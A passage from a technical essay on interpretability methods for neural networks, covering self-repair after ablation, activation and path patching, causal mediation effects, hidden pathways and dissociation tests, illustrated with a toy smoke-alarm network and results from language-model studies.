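Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect using the margin between the scores of the right and wrong names, which is 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating all three name movers reduced the margin only to 2.29, a loss of 11%, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backup heads at their ordinary outputs, which kept the heads from responding to the ablation, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This experiment is better evidence than the rise in the heads' contribution alone, because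 it shows that the heads' response was preserving the answer.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time by resampling. Some later attention layers then contributed more to the leading answer, and late feed-forward blocks, which usually lower that answer's score, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

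The GPT-2 study had suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might cause self-repair. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary, although it may contribute in models that use it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined

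self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is the amount the head itself adds to the token's score, ignoring later layers. Suppose a head adds 0.5, and resampling reduces its contribution to zero, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that some scores were higher after the ablation than before. They think ablation can still identify the most important components when repair is incomplete, because a few components matter far more than the rest. That seems reasonable for a rough search, but it doesn't help much with testing a claim about a particular head of middling importance.

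### Backups, counterweights and rescaling

Part of self-repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then with no other response

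change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct effect

With r = 1.02, an original score of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The head's effect therefore appears to be 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, but stress that the figure is rough.

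They also found neurons in late layers that partly cancel an earlier attention head's output. If the head adds 1 to a score and one of these neurons subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Often a few neurons account for much of the repair, but they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no last-layer neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

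Such a neuron is not a spare that waits for damage. It opposes the head all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair is in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each model that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much later units contributed to the right verdict. Their results fit a straight line:

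contribution = own part + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths well. A spare that switched on only after serious damage would instead give a flat line and then a jump. For 52 of the units γ was negative, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights.

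Their scale also shows why zero can be a poor replacement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. On the true statement, λ = 1 leaves the activation at 3, λ = 0 changes it to 2 and λ = −1 changes it to 1, so zeroing the neuron corresponds to λ = −2. The model then receives a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces.

The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task, but "counterweight" is too strong a word, because a backup head that normally helps a little and helps more as the name movers weaken also has a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on the name task follow the same law, all with negative γ. This doesn't show that any of the seven opposed the right answer in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the backup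 heads as a group already contributed 0.57 in favour of the right answer.

Components often oppose one another in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their contributions. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

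Both mechanisms can operate in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the backup response, which suggests that the backup heads also react to changes elsewhere in the model.

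It is not clear why training would produce self-repair, since models are not ablated in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving a running guess, so if one head does not perform a task, a later head that can perform it does. In support, they note that GPT-2's backup heads also move names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes their role on one kind of prompt. As evidence against the suggestion, they observed informally that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as induction heads.

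Self-repair may also be absent for some tasks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for animacy from four models, searched the rest of each model, and found almost no compact backup. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

### Joint ablation and its cost

Ablating several units together can address the problem of redundancy. If two units can each do the same job, zeroing both shows that the network needs at least one of them, even when zeroing either one alone has little effect. In GPT-2, ablating the name mover heads together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times the summed damage from ablating each head alone.

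It is hard to know which units to ablate together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The name movers and their backups total eleven heads, and there are about nine quadrillion ways to choose eleven heads from 144. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* notes that testing combinations could in theory recover every input to an OR gate, but that this turns circuit discovery into an NP problem, for which no efficient general solution is known.

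Automated searches avoid this work by removing one component after another and keeping those whose removal does harm, but the result can depend on the order of removal. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested its method on a small model in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. The method discarded the head it tried first and then had to keep the other. In the alarm network, a search that starts with A would likewise indicate that B detects smoke and A does nothing, while one that starts with B would indicate the reverse.

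Gong and colleagues propose a cheaper test for cases where the researcher already knows one set of important units, S. For every other unit u, they compute

growth = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact network

They measure effects on the model's whole output, but accuracy is enough to illustrate the idea. If S contains only A, zeroing B now lowers accuracy by 25 points instead of 0, so B's growth is 25. Zeroing C lowers accuracy by 25 points either way, and zeroing D has no effect either way, so both have a growth of 0. The test therefore distinguishes B, the spare neuron, from D, the useless one, and the number of runs increases only in proportion to the number of units.

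When the researchers ranked heads by growth on the name task, a randomly chosen backup head had a 94% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ordinary single ablation. The method did less well elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, growth agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method would also miss B if the alarm network had a third copy of the smoke neuron, because that copy would cover for B once A was removed.

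Joint ablation can also exaggerate how necessary each unit is. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal gives a model a chosen language impairment. Leaving one head out of a set undid the impairment for 4,484 of 4,600 heads. As the paper points out, this result follows largely from the search procedure, which had already pruned the sets until further pruning would undo the impairment. The result is therefore not strong evidence that nearly every head matters.

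### From loss to a particular function

When ablating a unit makes the network much worse at F, that shows at most that the network needs something about the unit, not that the unit does F. If a researcher zeroes T and tests the network only on smoke without gas, T looks like a smoke detector. Removing a recognising, bridging or responding unit on the path would cause the same errors.

A unit can seem to detect something while carrying no information. Suppose the alarm network has another neuron, K, which is always 1, and T fires when A + B + C + K is at least 2. The network behaves exactly as before. If we zero K, smoke still sets off the alarm because A and B provide the required 2, but gas alone no longer does. Zeroing C causes the same error, so K appears to detect gas. Because K is the same on every input, the mean, resampled and counterfactual replacements all leave it at 1 and correctly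 show no loss of information. K is what Clancy calls a helper.

Mean ablation isn't always safer than zero ablation. A and B are never at 0.5 on a real input, so the false alarms caused by setting them to 0.5 reflect how T handles values it never normally receives. Resampling A alone gives it a natural value, but can produce A = 1 and B = 0, a combination that no input produces. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling factor fixed, which limits the disturbance but doesn't remove this problem.

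A small experiment from 2026 gives an example in a real model. Its author, who did the work in their spare time and posted it on a forum, trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature fired when a word appeared for the second time. The author then ablated attention heads in that layer to find which one drove the feature:

| Head | Change in the feature with zero | Change with the mean |
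|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Zero ablation points to head 3 as the source of the feature. Under mean ablation, the largest change is an increase, from ablating head 2, so no head appears to drive the feature. Head 3 may resemble K, in that its average output keeps the feature active but its variation from input to input doesn't control the feature. Backup heads could also explain the mean-ablation result, and the author didn't try resampling to investigate further.

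The table covers one feature in one layer of one model, on artificial sequences, and the effect sizes come from one run, so it can't show how often the two methods disagree. They agreed about another feature, which fell by about 30% under both when the author ablated head 6. Still, repeating an ablation with a second replacement takes little work, and a claim that depends on the choice of replacement needs an argument for that choice.

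### Matched units and unrelated tasks

A researcher can test whether a loss is specific to the chosen units by ablating random units for comparison. The random units should come from the same layer, since damage to an earlier layer affects more of the network. They should also have activations of similar size and, in a transformer, writing vectors of similar length, since removing a larger contribution disturbs the residual stream more. She might draw 100 such sets, ablate each in the same way, and count how many do at least as much damage as the chosen set.

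Gong and colleagues used a closely related control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected 16 that resembled the name movers in depth, in how much damage their removal caused and in how far it shifted the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backup heads. The chance that a backup ranked above another head was about 40%, no better than guessing, compared with 94% after removing the name movers. The amount of damage therefore doesn't explain why removing the name movers exposes the backups.

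Comparison with random units is not enough by itself, as the alarm network shows. The four neurons in its first layer each have an activation of 1 on half of the inputs, so they are perfectly matched for comparison. Zeroing A and B lowers accuracy by 25 points, but so does zeroing three of the five other pairs (A and C, B and C, and C and D). The errors differ, however. Zeroing A and B makes the network miss smoke, while zeroing any of the other three pairs makes it miss gas.

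A researcher who ablates a unit should also measure tasks that the unit is not supposed to affect. Gong and colleagues checked how much their ablations changed predictions on unrelated text. Removing the name movers and the eight heads with the highest growth changed those predictions less than removing the name movers and eight random heads (0.14 against 0.24 on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The unrelated task should be about as fragile as the main one, because damage that ruins performance on a hard task can leave an easy one unaffected. To avoid mistaking a difference in fragility for a specific effect, a researcher can look for a double dissociation, in which ablating a second set of units produces the opposite pattern of losses.

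## Patching and whether a neuron carries an effect

In patching, a researcher replaces a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. If the output moves towards the output for the second input, the unit is a mediator.

### How to patch an activation

A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". To find the units that carry the landmark, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this procedure:

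1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt (the donor) and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the receiver), but overwrite one activation with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers compute the rest as usual, and measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every unit of interest.

The prompts should differ in only one respect, because that difference determines what the researcher can find. Both prompts here are in English, so patching between them can't reveal where the model stores the language. To test for that, the researcher could use "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the donor. Patching also can't detect the neuron K from the previous section, because K is 1 on every input and replacing its value with the donor's changes nothing.

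Zhao measures the result with a normalised recovery score, where m is some measure of the output:

recovery = (m with the patch − m for the receiver) / (m for the donor − m for the receiver)

Suppose m is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and it is −4 for the receiver and 4 for the donor. A patch that raises m from −4 to 2 has a recovery of 6/8 = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and 1 means it moved the output to the donor's value. The score is negative if the patch moves the output the wrong way, and above 1 if it moves the output past the donor's value. If both inputs give the same output, the score is undefined. This happens in the alarm network when there is gas in both runs, because smoke then makes no difference to the alarm.

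Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure a patch's effect by the difference between two logits rather than by a probability. A unit that adds 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability. But a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower the logit of the answer the model had favoured, and the resulting change in the logit difference looks like partial recovery. Researchers should therefore check the two logits separately.

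### Restoring and disrupting a behaviour

A researcher can patch in either direction. Denoising copies an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't, and tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies an activation the other way, and tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour.

The run with the behaviour has smoke but no gas, and the run without it has neither. Copying A from the smoky run into the smoke-free run makes A + B + C equal to 1, so the alarm sounds. Copying A in the other direction leaves B on, so the alarm keeps sounding. A is therefore sufficient to restore the alarm but not necessary to keep it sounding. Copying D has no effect in either direction.

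| Neuron | Best probe for smoke | Zeroing the neuron alone | Patching to restore the alarm | Patching to disrupt the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | no errors | alarm sounds | no change |
| B | 100% | no errors | alarm sounds | no change |
| D | 100% | no errors | no change | no change |
| T | 75% | misses everything | alarm sounds | alarm stops |

The probe and the ablation give the same result for A and D, but restoring separates them. Resampling A also separated them in the previous section, because resampling is patching from a random donor.

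Restoring works here because either A or B is enough to activate T. If T's bias is −3 instead, T needs all three of its inputs, and the results reverse. The inputs sum to 3 with smoke and gas together, and to 1 with gas alone. Copying A from the smoke-and-gas run into the gas-only run raises the sum only to 2, so the alarm stays silent. Copying A from the gas-only run into the smoke-and-gas run lowers the sum to 2, which stops the alarm. A researcher who doesn't know how the units combine should therefore patch in both directions.

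Restoring a late unit also restores the effects earlier units had on it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination promotes "Prize". If the other prompt consists of random words, disrupting the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word stops the model from answering "Prize". Only the neuron can restore the answer by itself, because its stored activation already reflects both words, so patching it successfully doesn't show that the head is irrelevant.

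A failed patch does not show that a unit is irrelevant. As Zhao notes, the donor's activation may be incompatible with the receiver's context, or the behaviour may depend on several units together.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. In a standard example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug has an indirect effect on the disease through the aspirin and a direct effect through everything else. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin.

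Let M(x) be the mediator's activation on input x, and let Y(x, m) be the output on x when the researcher sets the mediator to m. When the input changes from x₀ to x₁, the effects are:

total effect = Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

natural indirect effect = Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

natural direct effect = Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same and only the mediator changes, as in a restoring patch. The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the mediator stays the same, so it is what remains of the total effect after a disrupting patch.

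In one example, Vig and colleagues give the model the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They express the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron's activation to its value from the prompt with "man".

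In the alarm network, these are the effects of moving from no smoke to smoke when there is no gas:

| Mediator | Total effect | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total minus the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A and B together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The indirect and direct effects for A add up to 2, although the total effect is 1, because A can sound the alarm by itself and so can B when the researcher holds A at 0. The researcher therefore can't conclude from A's indirect effect that 100% of the effect passes through A and none is left for B.

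The last column is the interaction between the mediator and the paths around it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that it is also the difference between the two directions of patching:

effect of disrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

For A, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. In the version of T that needs all three inputs, with gas in both runs, A has an interaction of +1, because restoring has no effect and disrupting has an effect of 1. (Terms vary: Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the effect of disrupting the natural indirect effect and the effect of restoring the pure indirect effect.)

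They also show that the interaction can't exceed the product of how far the change of input moves the unit, how far it moves everything that bypasses the unit, and how sharply the later layers curve. If the later layers are linear over the relevant range, the interaction is zero. In a transformer, the residual stream always provides a bypass, so interactions are possible for every unit.

Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect in their data. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this by the similarity of the prompts, which differ in a single word and so produce similar activations. With less similar prompts, the two directions can rank units very differently. The researchers ranked every attention head in GPT-2 small by each direction and compared the rankings:

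| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, changing one word between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Name task, swapping the two names | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Name task, with three different names so that none repeats | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for the name task with three different names. A list of a model's most important heads can therefore depend heavily on whether the researcher restored or disrupted the behaviour.

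Both rankings miss heads that matter. One of GPT-2's name mover heads has the largest restoring effect of all 144 heads (2.575) but ranks only twelfth by disrupting effect (0.294). The heads that help detect a repeated name have restoring effects near zero, because their contribution depends on other heads that are inactive in a prompt without a repeated name. Nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by disrupting effect, but only one does by restoring effect.

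A's negative interaction reflects a backup, but a negative interaction doesn't by itself show that a unit has one. The four backup heads most similar to name movers all have negative interactions, yet three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. The interaction measures how a head's effect depends on the rest of the model as a whole, so it doesn't identify which other heads are responsible.

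Interactions also make it hard to add up the effects of groups of heads. Disrupting the 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the right name's margin over the wrong one by about 4.8, but disrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The heads outside the circuit raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is working and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is disrupted.

### Following a connection with path patching

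An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the unit's output. In path patching, the researcher passes the patched activation to only one of these components and the original activation to the rest, which tests a particular connection rather than the unit's overall effect.

A unit might affect the output only through a second unit, or it might affect the output directly while the second unit takes its activation as input and strengthens or weakens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish these arrangements, but patching the direct path has an effect only in the second.

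Path patching can also distinguish T from R, which copies T and drives the siren, as described in the discussion of Clancy's map. If a researcher copies A's activation from a smoky run and passes it only to T, both T and R turn on. Passing it only to R does nothing, because R doesn't read A. A bridging claim needs this kind of evidence, which shows both where a unit gets its input and what it affects.

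*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the search for connections that carry an effect. The method starts at the output, patches each incoming connection and keeps those that affect the output, then repeats this for the units those connections come from. It patches with activations from other inputs rather than zeros or averages.

### Scanning every neuron with attribution patching

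Exact patching requires a separate run for each activation. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so even a prompt of ten tokens has 368,640 neuron activations to patch. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation:

effect of patching u ≈ (u's activation for the donor − u's activation for the receiver) × ∂m/∂u

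The researcher takes the gradient on the receiver, so the estimates need one run on each input and one backward pass, the calculation used to find gradients in training. The formula assumes that the output changes at a constant rate throughout the patch. Zhao warns that this assumption can fail in transformers, because a large change can also alter attention patterns, gates and the rescaling of the residual stream.

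Attribution patching works badly on the alarm network. T's step function is flat on both sides of its threshold, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate for A is 0, the same as for D. Suppose instead that T rises smoothly but steeply, with T = σ(10(A + B + C) − 5), where σ is the function that turned a probe's output into a probability. Patching A into the smoke-free run now raises T from about 0.01 to 0.99, but the estimate is only 0.07 because the curve is nearly flat where the patch starts. That still ranks A above D, whose estimate is 0, but it makes A look unimportant. It is therefore safer to use attribution patching to list candidates and then patch those exactly.

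### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation measure different things even in a very simple model. Each unit i adds a contribution cᵢ(x) to a total, and the sign of the total determines the decision. Nothing else about the units interacts. If x₁ is the donor and x₀ the receiver, then

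change from patching unit i = cᵢ(x₁) − cᵢ(x₀)

change from ablating unit i = −cᵢ(x₀)

The effect of patching a unit depends on how much its contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its contribution for the input that receives the patch. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

The smallest version of Khemais's example has two units. Each contributes 1 for the donor, for a total of 2, and −0.5 for the receiver, for a total of −1. Patching either unit raises the receiver's total to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and flips the decision. Removing either unit raises the total only to −0.5, so the decision stays the same. Patching either unit is therefore sufficient to change the decision, but neither unit is necessary for the original one. Conversely, if a unit contributes −2 for both inputs and the receiver's total is −1, patching the unit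 changes nothing, but removing it flips the decision.

This result shows that the kind of disagreement people often attribute to self-repair can occur in a model where no unit responds to damage. But it depends on ablation removing the contribution entirely, as zero ablation does. If the researcher instead replaced the contribution with its average over the two inputs, the change would be (cᵢ(x₁) − cᵢ(x₀))/2, which is always half the change from patching and in the same direction. The two tests could still lead to different decisions.

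Khemais also tested small transformers that had to look up the value for a key. A marker indicated whether the displayed token was the key itself or a code for it. In one network, patching the output of the first feed-forward block had a median recovery of 1.043 and changed the model's top answer 85% of the time. After Khemais ablated the weights that feed that output, the network still got 57% of the relevant answers right.

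The two tests give different estimates of how much this block matters, but ablating it still causes 43% errors, so it doesn't look dispensable. Khemais also takes a recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy, which doesn't follow from the simple model. When two units contribute equally, as in the example, patching either one gives a recovery of 0.5. In that model, recovery exceeds 1 only if the rest of the network moves the total in the opposite direction.

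Real components also interact, whereas the model includes no interactions. Across 39 ablations in five networks, the model's predictions tended to be less accurate where the measured interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

### Patched activations outside the normal range

Like resampling, patching A alone into the smoke-free run creates a combination of activations (A = 1 and B = 0) that no input produces.

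Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching almost inevitably produces activations the network would not normally produce. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If the donor is at (1, 0) and the receiver at (0, 1), patching the first neuron gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common ways of editing activations in real models, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from normal ones.

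Abnormal activations are not always a problem. If a researcher sets D to 5, the alarm is unaffected because nothing takes D as input. The combination A = 1 and B = 0 is also fairly harmless here. T depends only on the sum A + B + C, which is also 1 when there is gas alone, so T is responding as it usually does.

A small change to the network makes the same patch misleading. Suppose T reads only B and C, but the alarm also sounds when another neuron, H, fires. H fires only when A is on and B is off. On real inputs A and B are always both on or both off, so H never fires and A has no effect. Patching A into the smoke-free run makes H fire and sounds the alarm, so the researcher wrongly concludes that A carries the effect of smoke. Grant and colleagues call a route like the one through H a hidden pathway.

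They give an example with three ReLU neurons whose activations add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. The two normal class A inputs score 0.25 and 0.5, and the normal class B inputs score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B activations gives scores of 0.5 and 0.25. Both are positive, so the edit seems to work. But the 0.5 comes entirely from a neuron that is never active on normal inputs from either class.

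As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited activations to the nearest mixture of normal class-A activations, after which the score is no longer positive. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the nearest mixture is the average of the two normal class-A activations, which itself scores 0. The check also removes the 0.25 that came from a neuron class A normally uses.

A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect in the contexts the researcher tests but change the output in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting how far the activations are from normal ones.

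Their proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which directions in the activations to patch. They add a term to the loss that the method minimises:

added term = ½|h′ − h*|² − ½ cos(h′, h*)

Here h′ is the patched activation vector, and h* is the average of normal activations for inputs that have the properties the patch is meant to produce. The term is smallest when the two match. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought patched activations closer to normal ones without reducing the patches' accuracy. In a small artificial network, a version of the term that covers only the relevant directions reduced one measure of the gap between patched and normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

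Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when activations are more normal, and that they tested the second version only in simple settings. The remedy also can't help much with a claim about a single neuron, because there are no directions to learn. In the alarm network, the normal activations for smoke have both A and B on. Making the patch normal would therefore mean patching both neurons, which tests a claim about the pair rather than about A.

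### From carrying an effect to having a role

Patching shows only that a unit carries an effect, even if every activation is normal. Restoring unit A, which has a recognition role, therefore gives the same result as restoring unit T, a candidate for a bridging role. To tell A and T apart, the researcher has to vary the input while keeping the output the same, and vary the output while keeping the relevant part of the input the same.

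One way to do this is to compare different donors. In this table, the receiver always has neither smoke nor gas:

| Donor | Alarm in the donor run | After patching A | After patching C | After patching T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Gas alone | sounds | silent | sounds | sounds |
| Smoke alone | sounds | sounds | silent | sounds |

The alarm sounds for gas alone and for smoke alone, but patching A has an effect only when the donor has smoke. The first two donors have no smoke, and patching A from either one has no effect, even though the alarm sounds in one of them. The effect of patching T instead depends on whether the alarm sounds in the donor.

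This still doesn't establish whether T stands for "smoke or gas" or for "sound the alarm", because the two agree on every input. The researcher needs an input that makes them differ, such as a mute button. Suppose pressing the button during a fire silences the alarm. T follows the condition if it stays on and the response if it turns off.

The same approach works in language models. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is "Mary". Replacing "John" with "Alice" in both places changes only the repeated name, while replacing "Mary" with "Alice" changes only the answer. A unit whose activation changes only with the first replacement is more likely to track the repeated name than the answer. Because that replacement doesn't change the answer, the researcher can't use the answer to measure a patch's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring something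 inside the model in some cases, such as how strongly a name mover head attends to the right name.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, describe a successful patch that could easily suggest the wrong role. They studied ESM2-8M, a small model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. Most proteins begin with methionine, and when the researchers hid the first amino acid, the model usually predicted methionine. Copying the hidden amino acid's last-layer representation from runs where it was at the start into runs where it was further along fully restored the prediction of methionine.

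The patch transferred information about position, which the model uses to retrieve a default answer. The researchers also tested 500 proteins that begin with a different amino acid, and the model still predicted methionine for most of them, so this representation does not recognise methionine itself.

An attention head in the last layer gets the methionine signal from a special token that marks the start of every sequence. Blocking the head's attention to that token did nearly as much damage as removing the whole head. Patching the token had little effect even though the model uses it, because the token's representation was effectively the same in both runs.

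## Dissociation between sets of neurons

Patching usually tests a unit on one kind of input. A claim that certain neurons handle grammar or arithmetic covers many tasks, so a researcher has to compare sets of neurons across tasks. If ablating a set harms one task and spares another, she has found a single dissociation. A double dissociation adds a second set with the opposite effect. Let L(X, 1) be the accuracy lost on task 1 after ablating set X. A double dissociation means that

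L(X, 1) > L(X, 2)  and  L(Y, 2) > L(Y, 1)

She should also check that L(X, 1) > L(Y, 1) and L(Y, 2) > L(X, 2). Each comparison is within one task, so it doesn't matter whether a point of accuracy means the same thing in both tasks.

The alarm network has a double dissociation, because zeroing A and B makes it miss smoke but not gas, and zeroing C does the reverse. Neurology offers a single dissociation. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) points out that patients with damage confined to the brain's language areas have serious trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason and work out what other people think.

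### Difficulty and unequal contributions

Ablation can impair one task more than another just because that task is harder. Suppose ten neurons all carry the same signal, and an easy task needs at least three of them while a hard task needs at least eight. Ablating any four neurons ruins the hard task and spares the easy one, although all ten serve both tasks equally. A double dissociation would rule out this explanation, because no choice of neurons would ruin the easy task and spare the hard one.

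A double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks use separate neurons. Suppose neurons P and Q both have an activation of 1. Task 1 succeeds if 2P + Q is at least 2, and task 2 succeeds if P + 2Q is at least 2. With both neurons working, each total is 3. Zeroing P lowers the totals to 1 and 2, so only task 1 fails. Zeroing Q lowers them to 2 and 1, so only task 2 fails. Each neuron contributes to both tasks, and the double dissociation shows only that the contributions are unequal.

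### Localizers

A researcher also has to decide which sets to ablate. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localizer: they scan the brain while the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and pick out the places that respond more strongly to sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted this to language models:

1. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the size of every unit's activation at the last token.
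2. They scored each unit by how reliably its activation was larger for sentences.
3. They took the 1% of units with the highest scores and ablated them.
4. For comparison, they ablated random sets of the same size.

Their units were the entries of the residual stream after each layer, not neurons in the feed-forward blocks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 of these, so 1% is about 1,310. The score was Welch's t:

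t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activation sizes for sentences and non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. A unit that averages 0.9 for sentences and 0.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for each, has a t of about 11.

In all ten models tested, ablating the selected units impaired language far more than ablating random ones. Removing 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With its top 1% of units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the ablated units were random.

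This shows that the selected units matter more for language than most units do. Showing that they matter more for language than for anything else would require testing a second kind of task. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task posed in words. Their result, unlike the one in patients, is therefore not a dissociation between language and reasoning.

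Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) suggest in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the localizer may have found outliers. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even recording their values imprecisely can severely damage a model's performance. Random sets would mostly miss these rare units, so comparing the localizer's units with random sets doesn't rule this out. However, large activations alone don't give a unit a high t, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies the numerator and denominator of t equally and leaves t unchanged. An outlier would also have to respond differently to sentences and non-words, which is possible but needs checking.

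The localizers for other abilities gave mixed results. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, then checked whether ablating the selected units hurt performance more on harder mathematics questions. It did in three of ten models. For social reasoning, they contrasted stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map, and found specialised units in four of ten models. They used only ten stories of each kind and tested each ability on one benchmark, so the failures are weak evidence that the other models lack such units.

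### Forty-six tasks in six large models

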